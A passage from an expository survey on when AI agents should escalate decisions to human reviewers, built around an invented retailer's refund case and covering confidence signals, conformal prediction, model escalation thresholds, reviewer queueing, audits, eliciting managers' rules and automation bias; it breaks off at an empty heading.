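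Another signal is a request's distance from known cases. Software can turn each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar lists. It can then measure how far a new request is from the nearest one already decided. A very unusual request will stand out. But if a customer adds "your colleague said this would be fine" to an ordinary request, the distance may hardly change, while a routine request in an unfamiliar language may appear far from any decided case.

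The agent can also check whether any rule covers the case. Bachar and colleagues let the model answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". They propose sending cases that lack evidence to senior reviewers, and using cases that the definitions do not settle to improve the moderation guidelines. The two inconclusive answers roughly correspond to missing facts and edge cases. The check works less well when a rule applies to a case but gives the wrong result. The 30-day rule plainly applies to the invented customer, who is four days late, so the check would find a rule. It may help to also ask whether the case contains a fact that the rule ignores but a reasonable person would consider relevant.

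Combining signals helps to some extent. Bachar and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict from several signals whether each answer was right. When GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, was tested on English text, the statistical model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one about 93% of the time, compared with 84% for the best single measure based on GPT-4o-mini's answer probabilities. Results on videos in 12 languages were mixed.

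They also report large cost savings, which are harder to accept because their formula counts each caught error twice, once as an error that no longer gets through and again as a deduction from the cost of review. A review in their setting costs about 64% as much as an error, so escalation saves money only if more than 64% of the escalated answers are wrong. Counting each caught error once removes most of the reported saving over never escalating.

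The worst failures occur when the agent mistakes an edge case for a routine one. An agent that has registered only "day 34" will state high confidence, give the same refusal twenty times, and find plenty of similar refusals on file and a rule that covers the case. Shaikh simulated this problem by making some of a model's failures produce the same signals as its successes. When 30% of failures did so, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37% because the misleading cases looked safe. The data are synthetic, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their details.

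Good calibration on average gives little protection against errors on edge cases. Suppose the invented agent handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 are edge cases, and reports a 1% chance of error on every request. If it gets 50 edge cases and 50 ordinary cases wrong, its overall error rate is 1%, as reported. But it gets half of the edge cases wrong and passes none of them to a person, because the chance of error it reports is always below the 2.5% threshold.

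### Learning to defer and conformal prediction

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists 31 papers on when a system should decline to answer or defer, starting with one by Chow from 1970. Two main approaches go beyond a fixed threshold.

In learning to defer, a model learns from examples which cases to decide and which to leave to an expert. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained the predictor and the deferral rule together so that the predictor could concentrate on cases where the expert was weak. This approach accounts for differences in reviewers' reliability. If the agent wrongly decides 10% of cases involving faulty headphones and the manager wrongly decides 20%, the agent should decide those cases itself, even when it has doubts.

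The method needs many examples of the expert's decisions, which edge cases do not provide. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds that systems trained on a fixed group of experts generalise poorly to new people. A retailer would face this problem when it appointed a new branch manager. The paper develops a way for systems to adapt to a new expert from a few demonstrations.

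Conformal prediction starts from an error rate that the organisation is willing to accept. Vladimir Vovk and others developed it, and he and Glenn Shafer published a well-known tutorial in 2008. The common "split" version could work as follows for the invented retailer, with an accepted error rate of 5%:

1. The retailer sets aside 999 decided cases that the model has not learned from.
2. For each case, it takes the probability that the model gave to the correct decision and subtracts it from 1. A high score means that the model considered the correct decision unlikely.
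3. It sorts the scores from low to high and uses the 950th as a cut-off.
4. For a new case, it scores every possible decision in the same way and keeps those at or below the cut-off. If exactly one decision remains, the agent carries it out. Otherwise it escalates.

If the new case comes from the same mix as the 999, the decisions that remain will include the correct one at least 95% of the time. This holds for any model, although a poor one will escalate more often.

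The guarantee is an average over all cases. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which applies the method to groups of AI models that can escalate to people, warns that this does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups. If 1% of the retailer's requests are edge cases, the agent could get every one wrong and still meet the 95% target. The average also includes escalated cases. If the agent acts on 40% of requests and the 5% that go wrong are all among those, 12.5% of its own decisions are wrong.

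*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) addresses the second problem by controlling the error rate among the answers the system gives. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) shows the limits of this kind of method by deriving a minimum rate at which a system must abstain and identifying conditions under which no certificate is possible. A change in policy also breaks the assumption that new cases resemble old ones.

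### How language models choose

Many organisations will tell a language model to escalate when unsure. *Act or Escalate?* tests when eight models choose to do so. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used four sets of records of human decisions and behaviour: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user rated higher. They used a fifth set, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, only as an extra check. Each model first made a prediction, then saw that prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

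Most prompts included a statistic about similar cases, for example that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. This gave the model an outside estimate of its accuracy. The researchers then calculated each model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

The thresholds differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, and the smaller GPT-5-nano's was 91%. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, by contrast, the larger model was more cautious, with a threshold of 81% against the smaller model's 56%. Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B had fitted thresholds above 100%, which means they would escalate more than half the time even if their predictions were certain to be right.

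Under the cost formula, a threshold of 53% makes sense if an error costs about twice as much as a review, and 91% if it costs about 11 times as much. For the invented retailer, an error costs 40 times as much as a review, which calls for a threshold of 97.5%. Switching models could therefore change how often an agent escalates without anyone having decided that it should.

Models also estimated their own accuracy poorly. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalations when the prompt contained no statistic, and found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

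They then tried to correct two of the models. Some prompts stated that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, and some runs let the model use extended thinking before answering. The table shows how often each model made the lower-cost choice at that ratio.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Extended thinking | 61.9% | 73.2% |
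| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs takes little effort, so an organisation should probably do it anyway, preferably with a model that reasons before answering. However, the runs with extended thinking used only 50 scenarios per condition, and newer models may respond differently.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) did better still. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of acting and compare it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

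But when they removed the statistic from the prompt, its score fell to about 84%. The arithmetic was still correct, but the model now made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. At the four-to-one cost ratio, where the exact figure matters most, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to apply the threshold but not to estimate p. An agent facing an edge case has the same problem, because nobody has statistics on how often it is right about staff promises.

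### When refusing is the right answer

A cautious system can refuse a request instead of escalating it. A customer who asks for a refund on day 90 and gives no reason should normally get a refusal, and sending her to a manager would waste her time and the manager's. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests whether models can choose between cooperating with a request, refusing it and escalating it. It uses 600 scenarios built from public records such as aviation accident reports and emergency management files. Each scenario has a neutral version and three others that add urgency, authority or social pressure.

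The researchers tested eight models, mostly small open ones, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, 2025 models that Google has since superseded. A single agent chose correctly 59.1% of the time on average and unnecessarily escalated only 3.8% of the cases that called for cooperation or refusal. The researchers then had three specialist agents look for policy violations, hidden harm and a need for oversight, and a fourth make the final decision. Unnecessary escalation rose to 28.3%, and accuracy fell to 55.5%.

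The final agent often gave too much weight to a single warning. When one specialist disagreed with the other two, Mistral Small followed that specialist 69.8% of the time if it recommended escalating and 0.2% of the time if it recommended cooperating. Removing the oversight specialist reduced unnecessary escalation in all three models where researchers tried it.

All three specialists looked for reasons not to cooperate, so the result may not apply to other designs. The researchers also ran each setup only once, and the line between refusing and escalating varies between institutions. Still, an organisation that adds a separate checker for every risk should measure how its escalation rate changes.

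### Reviewer capacity

An escalation rate that looks small can overwhelm the people who review the cases. Suppose that the invented agent receives 200 requests an hour and one reviewer can handle 10 an hour on average. If escalations arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour and the reviewer can handle μ per hour, a standard queueing formula gives an average of λ/(μ − λ) cases waiting or under review. The average time from escalation to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours. (The formula assumes that review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones.)

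| Share of requests escalated | Escalations per hour | Cases waiting or under review | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 5 | 1 | 12 minutes |
| 4% | 8 | 4 | 30 minutes |
| 4.5% | 9 | 9 | 1 hour |
| 4.75% | 9.5 | 19 | 2 hours |
| 5% or more | 10 or more | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Escalating 4.75% of cases instead of 4% adds only one or two cases an hour but makes customers wait four times as long. If the system escalated cases unnecessarily as often as the specialist agents in DiscernBench, it would send this reviewer more than 50 extra cases an hour.

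The decision to escalate a case should therefore account for the delay a review causes for everyone else in the queue. Saketos and colleagues show that, in their model, the best rule compares the expected loss from an error with the loss from a review, including this delay, so it escalates less as the backlog grows. In one of their settings, the loss from a review is a quarter of the loss from an error, so a case would normally be escalated when the chance of error exceeds 25%. Counting the delay raises this threshold to at least 30.6%, even when the queue is empty.

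This saves money, but it also means that the agent makes more decisions alone when reviewers are busiest. For a retailer, that could be January, when many late returns of Christmas presents arrive at once. If those are the cases managers most want a say in, the retailer needs more reviewers in January, or should drop low-value cases from review first.

### Auditing cases that the agent did not escalate

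An organisation that reviews only escalated cases learns only about cases where the agent was already uncertain. This is the selective-labels problem again, and a cautious algorithm like that of Saketos and colleagues does not remove it. Once the agent's decisions at a given confidence level appear reliable enough for the algorithm to stop escalating them, it receives no further evidence about that level, even if the cases change.

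The remedy is for a person to review a random sample of the cases the agent decided alone. The sample has to be random because reviewers who pick cases themselves will tend to pick those that look suspicious. If 120 randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the retailer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of the decisions the agent made alone are wrong. Reviewing 120 decisions at $5 each costs $600.

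A random sample will rarely include edge cases, though. If the retailer audits 1% of requests, a kind of case that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear in the audit only about once per million requests. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes a workload in which 95% of items are routine, 3% borderline and 2% defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defective items, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. She suggests instead sampling 40 of each kind and reweighting the results to match the real proportions.

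The retailer can sort requests by visible features, such as being up to two weeks late or mentioning a staff member, because it won't know which ones the agent got wrong until it audits them. If it audits half of the requests with these features and 1% of the rest, it can estimate the overall error rate by counting each audited case in the first group as two and each in the second as 100. It still needs the 1% sample because the features cover only the problems that somebody has already thought of.

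The auditor should decide each case before seeing what the agent did, since some reviewers approve without checking. Giving some cases to two managers separately also helps estimate q. If each is wrong 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 9.5% of yes-or-no decisions. If they disagree much more often on late returns after a promise, the retailer may not yet have decided what it wants.

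## Asking people about constructed cases

A retailer can find out how a manager would treat a customer who is two months late, before any such customer turns up, by describing one and asking her. A few well-chosen questions can rule out more explanations of her decisions than years of real requests. The drawback is that she is deciding about an imaginary customer and knows only the details given in the question.

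### Changing one feature at a time

In the invented refund case, 16 lists of required features fit the manager's approval, all drawn from the same four: a short delay, a promise, a trip and a single item. A contrast question takes the approved case, changes one feature and leaves the rest alone. Suppose she answers four of them like this:

| Change to the approved case | Her answer | Conclusion |
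|---|---|---|
| The customer is two months late | Refuse | She requires a delay of less than a week |
| Nobody made a promise | Refuse | She requires a promise |
| The customer has not been on a trip | Approve | The trip does not matter |
| The customer is returning three items | Approve | The number of items does not matter |

Each answer halves the number of lists, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. Three yes/no answers can distinguish at most 8 possibilities, so no other set of yes/no questions could always finish sooner. If each question takes as long as a $5 review, all four cost $20.

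With real cases, the next late customer will probably differ from the first in several ways, so if the manager refuses her, any of those differences could be the reason.

### Rules with alternatives and trade-offs

These conclusions hold only if the manager's rule is a list of required features. Suppose she refunds anyone less than a week late who has either a promise or a trip to justify the refund. If the agent removes one of these from a case that has both, the other still justifies the refund. She therefore approves both altered cases, and the agent concludes that neither feature matters. It will then refund a customer who is four days late for no reason, whom the manager would refuse.

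Trade-offs between features can cause more errors. If she approves any request with at least three of the four features, she will approve all four altered cases. The agent will conclude that she requires none of the features, and it will be wrong about the 11 of 16 combinations that have two features or fewer.

Experts do use rules like these. *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (2011) describes one that researchers obtained by questioning an expert about signs of breast cancer. In one part of the rule, the expert judged the shape and density of calcium deposits by five yes/no features. Either of the first two was enough by itself, and so were the other three together, which no single list of required features can express.

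The agent can guard against this mistake by asking a fifth question, about a customer who has *only* the features on its list. Given the answers in the table, this customer is less than a week late and has a promise, no trip and three items to return. If the manager refuses, her rule is not a list, and the agent needs to ask about cases that lack several features at once. She would refuse under either of the rules above.

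### Choosing the next question

A question is more useful when its answer is hard to predict. Each contrast question divides the 16 lists evenly. Asking about a customer with none of the four features would be nearly useless, because the answer would be a refusal under 15 of the 16 lists. When some lists are more likely than others, the question should divide the probability evenly instead of the number of lists. A capable model will already treat the promise as likely to matter, so asking about the trip first may be more informative.

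The same idea works for quantities. If the manager would approve on day 34 and refuse on day 90, the last day on which she would approve could be any of 56 days. Asking about day 62 halves that number, and six questions chosen this way are always enough to find the day.

This shortcut assumes that a manager who refuses on day 62 would also refuse on day 75. More generally, it assumes that adding a favourable fact never turns a yes into a no, which is called monotonicity. This cuts the number of possible rules for four yes/no features from 65,536 to 168. Without this assumption, the agent would have to ask about all 15 other combinations after the first approval to identify the rule. If the rule is monotone, ten well-chosen questions are always enough. A "yes" to the fifth question is then also enough to prove that the rule is the list.

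*LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (Kovalerchuk and Fegley, 2025) works through a larger example, in which a research team decides whether to apply for a grant. Seven yes/no factors give 128 combinations. The expert rejects a proposal that is strong in every respect except its fit with the funding call. By monotonicity, she would reject all 64 combinations that lack this fit. That answer and three others settle 83 of the 128 combinations. The other 45 lie mostly near the boundary between yes and no. Refusals of strong cases and approvals of weak ones are the most informative answers, but people give them least often.

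In the 1990s, Kovalerchuk and an earlier group of colleagues tried this with a radiologist, who answered fewer than 40 questions in under an hour. From the answers, the researchers recovered two rules based on 11 yes/no features, one for when to suspect cancer and one for when to order a biopsy. Asking about every combination of features for both rules would have taken 4,096 questions. They avoided some of these questions by grouping detailed features under broader ones and asking about the broader ones first.

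Monotonicity depends on the wording of the features, as Kovalerchuk and Fegley stress. In the refund example, it isn't obvious that returning a single item counts in the customer's favour. If the assumption is wrong, or the expert makes a mistake, the error spreads to every combination inferred from that answer. Software can catch some of these errors by checking whether the expert approved one case but refused another that should be better under the assumption.

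### Using a language model to draft the questions

Someone first has to think of the features, and a language model can help. Kovalerchuk and Fegley tested this with Perplexity AI, a search service that then used several models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, since replaced by newer ones. It wrote 20 sensible questions for the research team to consider.

It did worse at turning the answers into a decision. At first it replaced the 20 questions with 11 broader ones, which meant nobody would answer the originals. After the researchers told it to keep the originals, it used the broader questions as gates, so a single "no" blocked everything behind it. When they objected that this was too strict, it switched to a rule that the team should apply if at least six of seven broad questions received a "yes".

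Nobody on the team had chosen that threshold. It also gets three of the expert's four answers wrong in the worked example, which uses the same seven questions. She rejected a proposal with six yeses because it did not fit the call, and she accepted one with five and another with four.

When asked how to make sure that one of the broad answers was accurate, the model offered three formulas: a majority vote, a weighted score and a rule with a deal-breaker. All three gave the same result on the model's one example, but they can disagree. For a project with low impact but manageable risks and a good plan for publicising its results, the majority vote gives "yes" and the deal-breaker rule gives "no". A team that looked only at the model's example would not notice that the choice of formula matters.

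Kovalerchuk and Fegley also calculate that a model's guess at a team's rule could miss up to 99.7% of the combinations that the team would accept. They invented both the guesses and the team's rules, so the figure is not a measured error rate. Today's models would probably draft better questions and formulas, but they still could not know a team's criteria unless someone supplied them. It seems safest to let the model propose features and cases, and leave every verdict to the expert.

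### Generating cases from a policy

Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, take people out of the process altogether. Their system, built at the software company SAP, generates cases in which a customer's request conflicts with a written policy:

1. A language model extracts rules from the policy, each of them a single statement that someone could check. The system keeps the five most important, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations of rules for a request to challenge. A model then discards combinations that are logically impossible.
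2. The system chooses which tools the task will involve and searches a database for records that fit the scenario.
3. A model writes the customer's request and a list of things the agent must do. In one case, a customer wants to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie. The agent has to confirm the customer's identity and then refuse, because the policy does not allow exchanges between product types.
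4. The system checks that the records exist and that the right response is possible. If not, it starts again.

The researchers generated 15 tasks for each of three benchmarks, which covered airline customer service, retail customer service and managing a device. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 attempted each task eight times, and the researchers then trained six smaller open models on its successful attempts. Average progress through the test tasks improved for every model on every benchmark. The largest relative gain was 42%, for Qwen2.5-3B on the airline tasks, from 0.26 to 0.37. The largest model, Qwen3.5-35B, improved only from 0.81 to 0.82 on the same tasks. Each test set had only 10 to 15 scenarios, so chance could explain many of the smaller gains.

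In a separate comparison, training on cases that challenged a single rule worked best. It raised the average of Qwen2.5-3B's best attempts from 0.35 to 0.67, while cases that challenged two rules lowered it to 0.24 and cases that challenged three raised it only to 0.38. Perhaps single-rule cases work better because, as with contrast questions, only one fact can explain the refusal. This is only a guess, since there were so few test scenarios.

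The automatic process also makes mistakes that its own checks miss. When the researchers examined runs that the system had marked as successful, only 6 of 10 airline runs and 4 of 10 device runs were correct. They also compared the extracted rules with their own reading of each policy and found that 10% of the 40 airline rules were wrong. One rule forbade passengers to take more baggage than their free allowance, but the policy lets them pay $50 for each extra bag. A scenario based on that rule could match the database perfectly and still train an agent to refuse passengers who want to pay for extra bags.

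A manager who saw that scenario would probably spot the error at once, which is a good reason to show her a sample. She could also settle cases that the system cannot. The policy already determines the answer in most of EDGEGEN's scenarios, so they are not edge cases in the sense used here. But if the policy does not mention staff promises, the system cannot work out the retailer's view on them by combining written rules.

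### Interviewing people, and asking again after errors

Language models can also question people directly. In the GATE method, a model asks someone open-ended questions and then consults the transcript whenever it has to decide something for them. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) adds written rules and a test for when to ask again.

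The CLIPR method starts with about ten example requests, each with several acceptable responses but no indication of which one the user prefers. A model looks for differences between the responses that the conversation has not yet covered, such as whether a drink is hot or cold. It asks the user about these differences, then condenses the answers into a short list of rules.

Once the system is in use, the user accepts or corrects each decision. The system compares the accuracy of each batch of decisions with its average so far. After the first batches, it considers asking another question only if accuracy has dropped well below that average (by 1.5 standard deviations in most of the tests). A model then judges whether the errors point to a gap in the rules. If they do, it questions the user and proposes a revision, which takes effect only if it does no worse on decisions the user has already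 judged.

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR with four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both since superseded. In one set of tests, a model played the user and followed invented preferences. On ambiguous kitchen requests, CLIPR chose the preferred response 83.3% of the time on average, compared with 64.0% for GATE and 50.3% for models with no information about the user. On tidying a house, the figures were 47.8%, 33.8% and 28.0%. In a study with 30 real participants, CLIPR scored 84.0% and GATE 69.5% on familiar kinds of kitchen request. On unfamiliar kinds, the two were close, at 87.3% and 85.3%.

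Writing answers down as rules therefore seems worthwhile, but using a drop in accuracy to trigger new questions suits frequent errors better than rare ones. In a batch of ten, a single mistake lowers accuracy by ten percentage points, which may be within the normal variation. An agent that has always mishandled staff promises will show no drop, because those errors are already part of its average. If mistakes are expensive, a retailer would do better to consider asking a question after a single correction.

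When several people share the authority to decide, unlike in a household with one user, constructed cases can reveal their disagreements before a customer is involved. *PolicyCraft* (2024) describes a system in which group members propose a policy, discuss and vote on specific cases, and revise the policy in response. In a field study in two university courses, students who used the system reached more consensus and wrote course policies with more support than students whose software did not guide them in using cases. *Botender* (2025) adapts the idea for online communities designing a chatbot, and generates the cases automatically instead of having users write them.

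Disagreement may also mean that the case lacks a relevant fact. Kovalerchuk and Fegley suggest asking the dissenting expert for her reasons, because one more detail may lead everyone to agree. Two managers at the invented retailer might disagree about a promise until one of them asks whether a branch manager or a temporary assistant made it. Who made the promise then becomes a fifth feature, which adds one more question under the simple list rule.

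### Whether the answers can be trusted

The manager may treat a real customer differently from how she says she would treat an invented one. She may also give different answers to the same invented case on different occasions. In two studies, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first study had 30 participants and the second had 82. In the second, participants made their usual choice at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the pair, but only 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. They were also less consistent on pairs they found difficult.

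Edge cases are probably more like the divided pairs. Suppose the manager gives her usual answer 86% of the time, independently for each question. The chance that she gives her usual answer to all four contrast questions is 0.86⁴, or about 55%, so the agent would often infer the wrong list. Asking each question on three different days and taking the majority answer raises the chance to about 80%, but requires eight more questions.

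*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six kidney choices within and across sessions, and a retailer could do the same on a small scale. A manager who contradicts herself within an hour is probably unsure. If her answers are consistent within a day but change from month to month, she may have changed her mind.

Even perfectly consistent answers could differ from real decisions. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed nearly 60 articles that compared hypothetical choices with real or more realistic ones. The difference was often negligible in health studies, but large differences were common in studies of shopping and transport. In many studies, people misjudged how much they would pay in total or whether they would buy at all, but their hypothetical choices still gave a fair picture of how they traded one feature against another.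 None of the studies was about people deciding on behalf of an employer, but if this finding carries over to managers, contrast questions are a better use of hypothetical cases than asking how many late returns a manager would approve.

The review also suggests when to be careful. In one experiment, people overstated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher, perhaps because they like to think of themselves as generous. A manager could be similarly generous to fictional customers, since their refunds cost nothing. Another study found that people can give truthful answers to hypothetical questions about public goods if they believe their answers have a real chance of influencing policy. The retailer should therefore tell its managers that the agent will act on their answers.

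When the two answers differ, the hypothetical one may be the better guide. A manager may approve a refund just to keep a queue moving, but organisational judgement means what she would want on reflection. A constructed case gives her time to reflect, but it leaves out any fact its writer did not think of. This limited the radiologist's rules. When researchers compared them with the radiologist's own diagnoses in 30 cases, they matched in 18, and the other 12 depended on features outside the 11 in the questions. The retailer can reduce this problem by altering real requests instead of inventing customers, and by letting the manager answer "it depends" and explain what it depends on.

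## Learning from reviewers' corrections

When managers review an agent's work, they judge real requests, so the retailer doesn't have to invent customers to get their decisions. How much the agent can learn from a review depends on what the manager records. The agent learns almost nothing about the next late return from a click on "approve", but one sentence of explanation can eliminate half of the possible rules. The agent can also learn the wrong thing, because reviewers tend to accept the answer they are shown and two managers may correct the same decision differently.

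### What each kind of feedback excludes

Suppose the invented agent proposes a decision on the day-34 request and the manager responds in one of six ways. As before, a refund here would be consistent with 16 possible lists of required features, all drawn from a short delay, a promise, a trip and a single item.

| The manager's response | What the agent can conclude | Lists left |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a proposed refund | A refund is right here | 16 |
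| Rates the agent's reply 4 out of 5 | She was fairly satisfied with something | 16 |
| Overrides a refusal | A refund is right here | 16 |
| Edits the reply, changing "as a gesture of goodwill" to "as you agreed with our staff before your trip" | The promise, the trip or both matter | 12 |
| Overrides a refusal and adds "a colleague promised her" | The promise matters | 8 |
| Overrides a refusal and adds "you found the promise but ignored it when you checked the deadline" | The promise matters, and the agent went wrong when it applied the deadline | 8 |

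The approval and the plain override give the same information about the rule. The override is more reliable because the manager had to disagree with the agent to make it, whereas she can approve without reading. A rating is harder to use than either because she may have taken off a point for the tone of the reply.

The edit is ambiguous too, because the reviewer may only have wanted a friendlier letter. The written reason is clearer but probably incomplete. An agent that takes "a colleague promised her" as the whole rule will honour promises on day 90. Each of the eight remaining lists also requires a different combination of the other three features, and three contrast questions would identify the right list.

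The last correction leaves the same eight lists, but it also explains the mistake. If the agent had never found the promise, the retailer would need to improve its search of customer messages. Here the agent found the promise but gave it no weight, so the retailer needs to change how the agent applies the deadline.

Reasons have become much more useful as feedback. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) covers five forms of guidance: evaluative feedback, preferences, high-level goals, demonstrations and attention. A language model can also use a written reason, which a manager can type in a few seconds.

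### Recording where the error is

In the tourism pricing system described earlier, Zhang and colleagues made the location of the error part of the correction. The system stores each pricing policy as a tree of conditions, and every path through the tree ends in one price. Operators can override it at three levels:

1. At the path level, the operator picks a different branch of the same tree, because the model misjudged whether the order meets a condition.
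2. At the policy level, she switches to a different tree, usually because two policies overlap.
3. At the data level, she corrects the list of items in the order or the way the system grouped them into bundles.

Of the 3,842 orders that arrived as screenshots, operators edited the items in 47.9% and changed the bundles in another 2.8%. They switched policies in only 5.7% of the rest. To measure path errors, Zhang and colleagues checked the 1,349 remaining orders with consistent dates and group sizes, and found that the unit price was right for 85.2% of the products. Most corrections therefore concerned the data, but a company that logged only "operator changed the price" might have spent months teaching the model to read policies better.

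The levels can still be misleading about the cause of an error. Some of the wrong prices involved discounts that depend on evidence not recorded in the order, such as a military ID. These count as path errors, although the system was missing a fact.

For the invented retailer, a wrong purchase date would be a data error, and using the ordinary policy when a Christmas returns policy applied would be a policy error. The day-34 request fits none of the levels, because no written policy has a branch for staff promises. Operators of the tourism system can choose only among the options it offers, so a new exception requires someone to edit the policy. The retailer should probably add a fourth option, "no written rule gives the right answer". This would prompt someone to write a rule and give the retailer a count of its edge cases.

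### Collecting reasons during real work

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a trial in which 40 of Airbnb's customer support staff gave feedback while they helped customers. A language model drafted two replies using documents such as policies, guides and past cases. The staff member then took four steps:

1. She chose the better reply and recorded how much better it was.
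2. She recorded whether she used it, and why.
3. She marked which of the documents behind it were relevant.
4. She added any knowledge that the system lacked, such as a policy or a practice that nobody had recorded.

Staff did this for more than 5,000 cases, and the researchers used the results to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. The share of relevant documents the system found rose from 63.4% to 70.8%, and its helpfulness score rose from 0.658 to 0.713. Training on feedback collected outside live work, from logs and simulated cases, raised them only to 67.0% and 0.691. A version of Mixtral 8x7B, which newer models have long since overtaken, wrote the replies. Other models produced the helpfulness score.

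Preferences alone were a risky signal. Training on strongly preferred replies raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but made citations less accurate. Staff evidently liked some replies that they would not send. When the researchers kept only preferred replies that staff had also used, helpfulness rose less, to 0.718, but citations became more accurate than before.

The fourth step, recording missing knowledge, matters most for edge cases, and it depends on when staff do it. In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of the entries staff made during the conversation, but with only 63.9% of those made afterwards. For the other three steps, waiting made no clear difference. A retailer should therefore ask staff for the reason for an exception during the conversation, even if it leaves the other questions until later.

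Excluding the most extreme values, the average times for the four steps add up to about ten minutes per case, or nearly two hours a day at the trial's rate of 11 cases per person a day. Zhao and colleagues report that these staff remained about as productive as their co-workers, but the trial was fairly short, and they warn that people may tire of giving feedback.

*Enabling Self-Improving Agents to Learn at Test Time With Human-In-The-Loop Guidance* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether explanations add anything to bare decisions. Its system, ARIA, decides whether a user of the payment service TikTok Pay is the same person as someone on a watchlist. ARIA makes a first judgement, answers a set of questions about its assumptions and gaps in its knowledge, and rates its confidence as high, moderate or low. Unless its confidence is high, it asks a compliance expert, up to a fixed number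 of questions. The expert can reply with the right answer, an explanation or a rule, and ARIA stores the reply for later cases.

The researchers ran ARIA in date order on 11,846 real cases, 156 of which were true matches. The table shows the results with GPT-4o, which newer models have since superseded.

| | True matches found | Other users correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without ARIA | 70.5% | 65.4% |
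| 100 questions, right answers only | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| 100 questions, any kind of guidance | 83.3% | 74.2% |
| 1,000 questions, any kind of guidance | 89.1% | 80.3% |
| No limit (3,121 questions) | 94.3% | 88.1% |

With 100 questions, the fuller guidance helped ARIA find six more matches and clear about 330 more of the other users. The six extra matches could easily be luck, but the extra clearances are harder to dismiss and are good evidence for collecting explanations. They are not good evidence for letting ARIA decide alone, because even with 1,000 questions it would have wrongly matched about 2,300 people, and a match usually prevents someone from opening an account.

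### Reviewers who see the answer first

ARIA sends the expert its own assessment with each question. This makes the question quicker to answer, but the expert may then shift towards ARIA's view through anchoring (the pull of a first answer) or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it).

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how AI suggestions affect the labels people choose. In a preregistered experiment, 410 online workers marked the themes in quotations from community conversations about subjects such as vaccination. Five workers labelled each quotation, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Without suggestions, these majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned. When workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented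 the labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference.

The influence is hard to detect afterwards because it looks like reliability. When the software had already highlighted GPT-4's labels, all five workers chose 38% of them, compared with 8% without suggestions. GPT-4's accuracy score, measured against the majority's labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its labels had not changed. If the invented retailer's managers see the agent's answers while labelling held-out cases, the agent will also look better than it is.

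These workers had no special knowledge of the subject, but experts are also susceptible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of very experienced ones from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment began with ten correct suggestions to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong, so the figures do not apply directly to normal practice.

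*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of a system's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Replacing the human reviewer with a second model does not avoid the problem either. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of the eight models tested as judges gave lower scores on average when they also received information about an earlier evaluation.

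Some evidence points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish them, which suggests that doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. However, the comparison covers whole sets of notes, so it could miss an influence on a few difficult cases.

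### Approving without checking

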